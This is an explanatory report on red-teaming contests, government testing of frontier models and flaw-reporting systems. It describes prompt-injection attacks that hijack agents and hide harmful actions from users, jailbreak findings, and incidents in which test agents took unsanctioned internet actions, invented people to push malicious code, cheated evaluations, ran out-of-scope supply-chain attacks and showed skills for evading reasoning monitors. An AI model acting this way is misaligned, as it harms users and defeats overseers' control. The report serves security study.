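The exercise was part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, and the agency did publish a report on that programme's pilot. The pilot used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks (NIST, 2025). Red teamers tried to make one application reveal television plots, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They tried to make another produce recipes with ingredients the user could not eat, and a third give false travel directions. Such tasks are safe to publish in full, but they provide little evidence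 of how a model responds when there are strong reasons to refuse a request.

Even these simple tasks were hard to judge. Before calibration, annotators made 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of them they could not decide. In the calibrated set, they found violations in 49 of 267.

Judging gets harder across cultures. McGregor and colleagues noticed at DEF CON that a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and welcome in another. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a contest on this problem in late 2024, also with Humane Intelligence. People from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models, in English and in their own languages. A panel from one country would have struggled to recognise many of the stereotypes involved.

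### Gray Swan's first agent contest

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run the largest contests since then on its website, the Arena. Its first contest, announced for 7 September 2024, offered $40,000 to people who could jailbreak chatbots (Dziemian, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*). Matt Fredrikson, the company's co-founder and chief executive, later told Kahn (2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*) that contestants had jailbroken some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak those too within about a day.

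The company then moved on to agents. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, contestants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest. An automated judge assessed each entry first, and UK AISI experts heard appeals. On 2 April, Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute (now US CAISI) had joined as a second judge.

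Contestants had to make an agent leak private information, adopt a forbidden goal, produce banned content or take a banned action. Most of the $171,800 in prizes went to those who succeeded most often or first, but Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* reports that the company set aside $10,000 for people who found agents refusing legitimate requests. Such refusals matter because a developer can make any agent look secure by having it refuse nearly everything. Another $5,000 went to newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to succeed. The ten most successful contestants could also get a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or UK AISI.

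Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Contestants produced every targeted behaviour on every model. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% per session, but a session could include many attempts, and the rate per attempt was about 3.4%. The session rate was 27.1% when contestants hid instructions in material the agent read, and 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly.

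Afterwards, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten were enough to produce nearly all of them on most models. Attacks that had beaten the more secure models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One reusable attack, adapted only by changing the request, produced 58% of the behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

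More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but it was not proportionally harder to attack. Letting models reason for longer also made little difference. Zou and colleagues planned to keep the benchmark private and update it through further contests, so that developers couldn't train their models on the known attacks.

### Attacks that the user never notices

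Microsoft meanwhile ran a more specialised contest on hidden instructions. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) explains that contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant, and an attack counted only if the assistant retrieved the email and called a tool with the right details. Attacks also had to get past particular defences, so the contest tested those as much as the model. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) offered four prizes worth $10,000 in total and set an end date of 20 January 2025, with a possible extension if too few teams had solved some levels. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) gives dates that run into February, so some defences had probably held up well. The organisers released the attacks as a dataset for people building new defences.

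Gray Swan's next large contest added a requirement to hide the attack from the user, because an agent may take many actions before it answers and few people read the log. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave a reply that did not reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The hijacked assistant marks an email about an important contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

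A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an automated judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The organisers hid the models' names so that contestants couldn't concentrate on a famous one.

| | Agent contest, 2025 | Hidden-instruction contest |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AISI as sponsor and judge; the US institute as a late co-judge | UK AISI as sponsor and co-designer; US CAISI in the analysis |
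| Models and scenarios | 22 and 44 | 13 and 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The two success rates are close by coincidence, since the contests used different models and different tests. In the second contest, contestants again beat every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Agents that used software tools were easier to hijack (4.8%) than those that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

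The concealment rule lowers these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the concealment rule in only about half of those cases. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company that cares more about stolen files than about whether the user notices.

To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. An attack that beats the strongest model will therefore probably work on most other models, while success against a weak model is little evidence that an attack will work on the rest. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one contestant,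 worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The same test gives some evidence of progress. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But contestants could adapt their attacks only to the older model, so better security may not explain the whole difference.

The organisers limited who could see the working attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the UK and US institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. CAISI, the US institute, explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it helped with the analysis and will use the data to improve its own security tests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) promises new contests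 every quarter and ends by inviting readers to buy Gray Swan's products. The company has a commercial interest in alarming results, and some of its co-authors work for developers whose models it tested.

The contestants gained less than the developers and institutes, which got thousands of working attacks for a few dollars each. In both contests, the prize pool came to about $86 per participant, although the winners took much more. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, asks whether such exercises protect the public or merely use it as a resource. Similar complaints followed the Twitter bounty, where most entrants worked for nothing.

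### Why a success rate is not a rate of harm

It is tempting to read Opus's 0.5% as meaning that one in 200 uses of the agent goes wrong. The figure is a share of attacks, and most of what an agent reads is not an attack. A rough estimate of harm would need two more numbers:

hijackings per day = items read per day × share of items that carry an attack × success rate per attack

Suppose an agent reads 2,000 emails and web pages a day and one in 10,000 carries a serious attack. At a success rate of 0.5%, attackers would hijack that agent about once every 1,000 days. With a million such agents in use, there would be about 1,000 hijackings a day. In the contest announcement, Dziemian calls 0.5% a persistent weakness because agents may read thousands of items a day. That is reasonable for a large fleet, but the risk depends on how many of those items are attacks, which the contest did not measure.

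Contestants could also see the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker might have to guess what the user had asked for and which tools the agent had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

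The bound also understates the risk, because it averages over every attempt, including beginners' experiments. A criminal who buys or copies one of the 44 attacks that beat Opus could expect it to work about half the time or more on another company's agent in a similar situation, even if only 2% of attempts on that agent succeeded in the contest.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 13, or 35%. Some scenarios probably drew more attempts than others, but much of the risk seems to lie in particular tasks. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle invoices would learn more from the results for similar tasks than from the overall rate.

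The figure also depends on who attacks and when. In the 2025 contest, OpenAI's o3 joined late, after contestants had practiced for weeks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its rate. In the later contest, a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes and could reuse a method that worked. Successes against each model accumulated fairly steadily, perhaps partly because of this reuse. In Anthropic's February 2025 demo, by contrast, nobody passed every level until the sixth day.

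The rates are more useful for comparing models tested under the same conditions. Most models each faced 130 to 160 attackers, who didn't know the model's name, and the ranking stayed much the same throughout, so the gap between 0.5% and 8.5% probably reflects a real difference in security. The gap between 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 is weaker evidence, because a few determined contestants could have produced it.

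### A bigger prize and fewer people able to win it

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, again on hidden instructions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, seven and a half times the previous contest's pool. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Its public contests use only models with their safeguards on. Developers can also hire the company to run private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted testers who sign non-disclosure agreements.

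The new rules reflect how capable the agents have become. A person must stay in charge of each agent under test, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. Before a contest, the company and outside testers try to break out of the simulated environment. During the contest, staff watch for signs that an agent has broken out.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill because the attacker may have to prepare a website or plant images on a forum. About 15,000 people joined the Arena's online community, and Fredrikson said the number had held steady only because the company worked to keep them interested. He still thinks a student with no technical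 background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new site has practice challenges and training certificates for beginners.

The published turnout fits his account, with almost 2,000 people in the 2025 contest and 464 in the next. But the prize pool had shrunk almost exactly in proportion and the later contest was shorter, so the drop could be due to less money, less time or greater difficulty. The $300,000 contest should help separate these explanations if Gray Swan publishes how many people entered and how experienced they were. Without those figures, a lower success rate could mean either that the models have improved or that the best attackers have stopped entering.

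## Government institutes testing models with developers

Several developers have agreed to open their systems to UK AISI and US CAISI. The institutes can therefore start testing earlier and see more than entrants in public contests, who attack a finished product from outside.

### How the arrangement works

In February 2024, UK AISI announced that it had begun testing models before their release. That April it agreed with its new US counterpart to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. In August the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the memoranda gave the institute access to new models before and after release. The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November and OpenAI's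 o1 in December. UK AISI later added a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft.

In a typical round of testing, the developer gives the institute access to a model or safeguard, and the institute's staff attack it and report what they find. The developer then makes changes, and the institute tests again. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week during this testing in 2025. Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers at critical times.

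The developer decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of the model's risks, describes one such decision in September 2026. OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. UK AISI contributed test results to the card.

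UK AISI publishes many of its own findings, but sometimes weeks after a model's release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its most worrying result on 28 September. AISI's findings on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about two weeks after that model's release. The Prime Minister saw them before the public did, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (TRT Haber). A business that adopts a new model at launch may therefore have to rely on the developer's summary of what the government found.

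### What testers receive

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, describe the companies' work with the institutes. Both companies had given the testers much more than bug bounty participants get.

| Access | What testers can do with it | Which company described it |
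|---|---|---|
| Models with safeguards removed | Measure what the model can really do, and build up an attack in stages | Both |
| Prototypes of safeguards | Find weaknesses before customers depend on them | Both |
| Internal rules on forbidden content | Aim at the most important cases without guessing | Both |
| Details of how the safeguards work | Design attacks for a particular defence | Both |
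| Classifier scores | See whether a change brings an attack closer to success | Anthropic |
| The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | See why a monitor missed something | OpenAI |
| The power to switch off single defences and account bans | Test one layer at a time, and keep going after a suspicious request | OpenAI |

Ordinary attackers don't have these advantages, and OpenAI points out that some of the flaws would have been much harder for criminals to find. A flaw that testers find this way may never affect the public. But if they find none, that is much better evidence that the model is secure than an unclaimed bounty, because these testers could see how close they were getting.

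Both companies also recommend long collaborations. OpenAI concluded that they yield more than a single evaluation before a launch does. Anthropic concluded that testers need time to learn a system before they can find its more complex flaws, but it wants bug bounties as well.

### What the 2025 work found

CAISI's best-documented find was a pair of new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's testers had early access, which helped them understand how the product was built, and they later attacked the released version. Under certain circumstances, the flaws would have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

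The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. OpenAI attributes this view to CAISI, while CyberScoop attributes it to OpenAI's own engineers. A busy triage team might well have closed the report at that point. CAISI's staff knew both conventional security and AI, and they got past the defences by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time, which would only just meet the threshold for prompt injections in OpenAI's later safety bounty. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

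From May to August 2025, UK AISI specialists looked for universal jailbreaks in the biological misuse safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed settings that let harmful material in or out without moderation.

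VentureBeat reported that a separate group of 16 researchers with relevant PhDs attempted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. It also reported that red teams found seven universal exploits, and it credited this mostly to UK AISI's access to internal reasoning and policies.

By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks on the full system, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that it would probably catch and ban anyone who seriously tried this. That inference is reasonable for an attacker using one account, but an attacker using many would be harder to catch. UK AISI tested with the banning system turned off, so its tests did not directly measure how well bans would stop such an attacker.

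The government testers found some of the flaws in Anthropic's classifiers only after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so general that the company restructured the safeguard. The testers also built an automated system that turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Almost everything the public knows about this work comes from the two companies. UK AISI's own account, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' websites. Neither company says how many attacks failed, and OpenAI does not quantify "substantially". The one-day repair is a specific claim, but it covers the two flaws that were probably easiest to isolate.

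### The incident of July 2026

A year later, UK AISI was testing much more capable agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one of the institute's own tests, in which seven models tried to break into cyber ranges (simulated computer networks). In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs influenced each other, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's natural rate of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages and account details for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

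In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though a few actions had a limited effect. It also acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being careful.

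No agent escaped from AISI's test environment. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't cover how the agents could use the internet, according to OpenAI (2026). In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

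AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agents knew their targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which an agent decided that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably genuine, but seems to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the exercise.

The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. On 21 July, four days before the exercise began, AISI had already announced that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

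AISI's staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier. General security monitoring caught it, since nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert.

The institute now requires a reason for giving agents internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, checking that tasks have a legitimate solution, and reviewing old evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. It also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In October it published an update on its security changes and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

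Private testers have had similar trouble. In late July the security company Irregular told OpenAI that a test environment meant to be offline had been connected to the internet, and that a model had broken into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. OpenAI responded to both incidents by reviewing when outside testers may lower safeguards or go online. Stricter terms should make testing safer, but they also give developers another reason to refuse access.

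### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI ran its next major test of unsanctioned behaviour in a simulation rather than on the live internet, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that others rely on, against targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

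Astra often asked permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the testers had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try a less conventional approach.

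AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result, so the institute says only that the model could possibly attempt this elsewhere. The standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks.

OpenAI's system card, published three weeks earlier, was more favourable. The company called Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The two findings could both be true, because OpenAI's figure comes mostly from routine work, while AISI put the model in a situation where it had already failed and an attack might help. AISI's percentage also counts only completed attacks, so it rises with skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.5 might have scored zero partly because it couldn't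 finish one. AISI's result is more relevant to hard security work, and OpenAI's to everyday programming.

UK AISI also examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems that would take a person 31 minutes. Sol could do the same only for problems that would take a person less than four minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. However, the institute had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model does evade monitors.

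The same section of the card says that OpenAI's service gave AISI summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80% were missing on long simulated attacks. AISI intended to use those summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, so if the gaps remain, one of its planned safety measures will work only part of the time.

### A test that lasted less than a year

The institute spent five months building its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy had stronger defences than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design.

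In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, at 95% confidence.

The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and one of the standard Windows protections was disabled. The network was also small and, unlike most real ones, used no cloud services. AISI ran all the tests without internet access. A router error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. AISI will correct this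 starting position in the next version.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he told organisations to reassess their defences urgently. His agency said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. A bug bounty could hardly have produced this advice, because its organiser might have learned that the model was dangerous but would have had no particular duty to tell other organisations' security staff.

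### Paying for better tests

The range's short life shows why the institutes also fund research. Tests lose their value once every model passes them, and the people best able to write hard questions about virology or network defence mostly work outside government. In November 2024, UK AISI opened a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for "scaffolding", the software that lets a model act as an agent. Contributors can earn money by building these tools, without having to find a flaw in a model.

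UK AISI's grants support slower work. The systemic safety programme offered up to £200,000 per project, and the institute announced 20 awards in April 2025. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. Its total funding had reached £27 million by then, an average of £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60. UK AISI also gives away much of its testing software, starting with the Inspect framework in 2024, so researchers with no government connection can run some of the same kinds of tests.

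National institutes have tried to make their tests comparable. In July 2025, AISI reported a joint exercise to test agents, covering fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information. A year later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul to continue working on shared practices. Joint testing is useful because a small change in method can alter a result. AISI has shown that agents look more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so two institutes that set different limits could reach different conclusions about the same model.

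### How independent are the institutes?

Both companies call their agreements voluntary, so a developer that disliked an institute's findings could stop sharing its models. In principle, this gives the testers a reason to be lenient. UK AISI also aims both to inform governments about risks and to help developers improve their security. These aims can conflict, because a developer will share information more readily with an adviser than with an examiner that may embarrass it publicly.

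So far there is little evidence of self-censorship. UK AISI published the Astra result although it was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claims, and it identified Mythos 5 as the main cause of the problem in July while admitting its own mistakes. However, outsiders can't see findings that an institute withholds, and in at least one known US case, NIST never published an exercise with 139 successful attacks.

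Neither institute needs a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it behind the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Without a developer's cooperation, the institutes can still test the public version of a closed model like any other customer, but they would lose access to the prototypes, the unprotected models and the scores.

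Political priorities also change what the institutes look for. The US body dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025, and its mission moved towards national security, standards and American leadership, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. It still studies how chatbots inform voters and flatter their users, but the collaborations that the two companies described in 2025 dealt only with security and weapons. A good result from those collaborations is not evidence about whether a model is biased or gives bad medical advice.

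The argument for government institutes is that they know things most private testers don't and that developers will tell them more. Few private testers have a legitimate way to learn in detail which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous. Anthropic worked on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, and reports that together they built a classifier that now checks real conversations with Claude. The company could do the engineering but needed the government to say what to look for. Developers are also unlikely to give an unprotected model to a stranger, however skilled.

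On balance, the institutes' technical findings deserve more weight than most bounty results, especially when the institute publishes its own test conditions and caveats. Readers can infer very little when an institute publishes nothing about a model, because outsiders can rarely tell whether it tested the model thoroughly, tested it for a few days or never received it.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

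One remedy for evaluators' short access to models is to have them work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

METR's investigation of three earlier security incidents at Anthropic gives some idea of what such access could involve. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that Anthropic believed were offline. Anthropic says that METR is allowed to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR has far more time and freedom than UK AISI had with Astra, but it is investigating particular events. A permanent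 evaluator would need similar access before anything had gone wrong, and some protection against being dismissed after an unwelcome finding.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

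An auditor could check whether a company follows its own procedures, which bounty hunters and visiting government testers are not well placed to do. But this check would not show whether the procedures are strong enough. The accord will add the most if its auditors can see failed tests and rejected warnings as well as finished reports, and if the company cannot decide what they publish.

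## Receiving, sorting and passing on reports

A report is useful only if it reaches people who can check it and fix the flaw, and an AI flaw may need fixes at several companies. Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make AI assistants from three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, forward their users' private messages to a stranger. Alder runs its model only on its own computers. Birch also licenses its model to other firms, which build it into their products. Cedar publishes its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download a copy and run it.

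### One flaw at three companies

Each company first tries to reproduce the attack. It works in 12 of 20 attempts at Alder, 14 at Cedar and six at Birch. If Birch required attacks to work at least half the time, as OpenAI's safety bounty does, it would reject the report even though almost a third of the poisoned invitations succeed.

The companies then rank the flaw's severity. Alder's assistant can send messages without asking, so Alder calls the flaw critical. Birch's assistant shows the user each message before sending it, so Birch calls the flaw moderate. Cedar's model can't send anything until somebody connects it to an email account, so the severity depends on products Cedar may never have seen.

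Researchers often can't check these rankings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade jailbreaks against private rubrics, and that one developer might barely care about a flaw that another puts in its top category. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and even his staff find that developers dispute severity and decide alone when to fix flaws. The invented case shows that rankings can differ for good reasons. But unless developers publish their rubrics, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has such a reason or wants to play down a bad result. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a shared severity scale, though only for cyber jailbreaks.

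Next, the triage staff have to find someone who can act. Alder's product team could make the assistant ask permission before it forwards anything to a new address, which would help no matter how the attacker words the invitation. The team that trains the model could teach it to ignore such instructions, which takes longer but also protects other products. Birch must also warn its customers, because some of them may have built assistants that send messages without asking.

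After the repair, staff should test again and ideally ask the finder to try too. If the original invitation now fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, and the test doesn't cover reworded versions. AI-written repairs to ordinary software can also be incomplete. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes a test by researchers at the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one existing line of attack open.

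The last steps are to tell others and publish. If Alder finishes in ten days and explains the attack in public, criminals can use it against Birch and Cedar. The three companies therefore need to agree on a publication date, but the researcher may be the only person who knows all three are affected.

### Twelve places to send a report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in their FLARE-AI study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Some belong to developers, and the rest belong to security bodies or public databases. The table shows seven of the 12.

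| System | What it accepts | Fields on the form | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 7 | 4 | No |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty form | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 | 8–9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| CERT's coordination centre (CERT/CC) | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
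| CISA, the US cyber defence agency | Security incidents | 28–45 | 18–20 | No |
| ATLAS, run by the non-profit MITRE | Incidents | 53 | 15 | No |

The study identified five problems, the first being that the systems are hard to find. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms, and fewer still knew about CERT or CISA. They were also unsure what would happen to a report. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymity, which matters to researchers who fear losing their accounts. Nine have a route to publication, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

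Reports sent to the right address can still go unanswered. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

The second problem is unclear scope. Google, for example, defines four types of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty. Databases also classify harm differently, so their records are hard to combine.

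Third, many forms collect the wrong information. Most specifically ask only for the model's name, but engineers also need to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. They also need the person's location, because laws differ. Only the CERT and Google forms ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for deciding what to handle first. MITRE's form covers 19 of the kinds of information the researchers looked for, even though it has 53 fields, while a 29-field framework from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, covers 21.

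The fourth problem is that recipients rarely pass reports on, so the finder has to contact each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The fifth problem is a lack of guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people at AI developers. Some security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Red teamers warned that reports differing only by small changes to the prompt could flood the system. Academics pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to one person but a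 great deal across millions, so the form now has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, so the design may suit people elsewhere less well.

### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions. One screens out child abuse material, and the other two sort the report into one of four types.

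| | Someone could use the flaw maliciously | Malicious use is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| It has already caused harm | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| It has not caused harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The calendar flaw is a vulnerability, but it becomes a security incident once somebody uses it to steal messages. The finder may not know whether that has happened, so the companies should check their logs whatever the finder answers. The form then shows only the questions relevant to that type of report. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required.

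The finder names the affected models, and the system suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The finder can change this list before sending the report. The system writes the report in a machine-readable format and can convert it for recipients such as CERT/CC. It is designed to give developers the full technical details but public databases only what is safe to publish. By default the site keeps no copy, so it doesn't build up a collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

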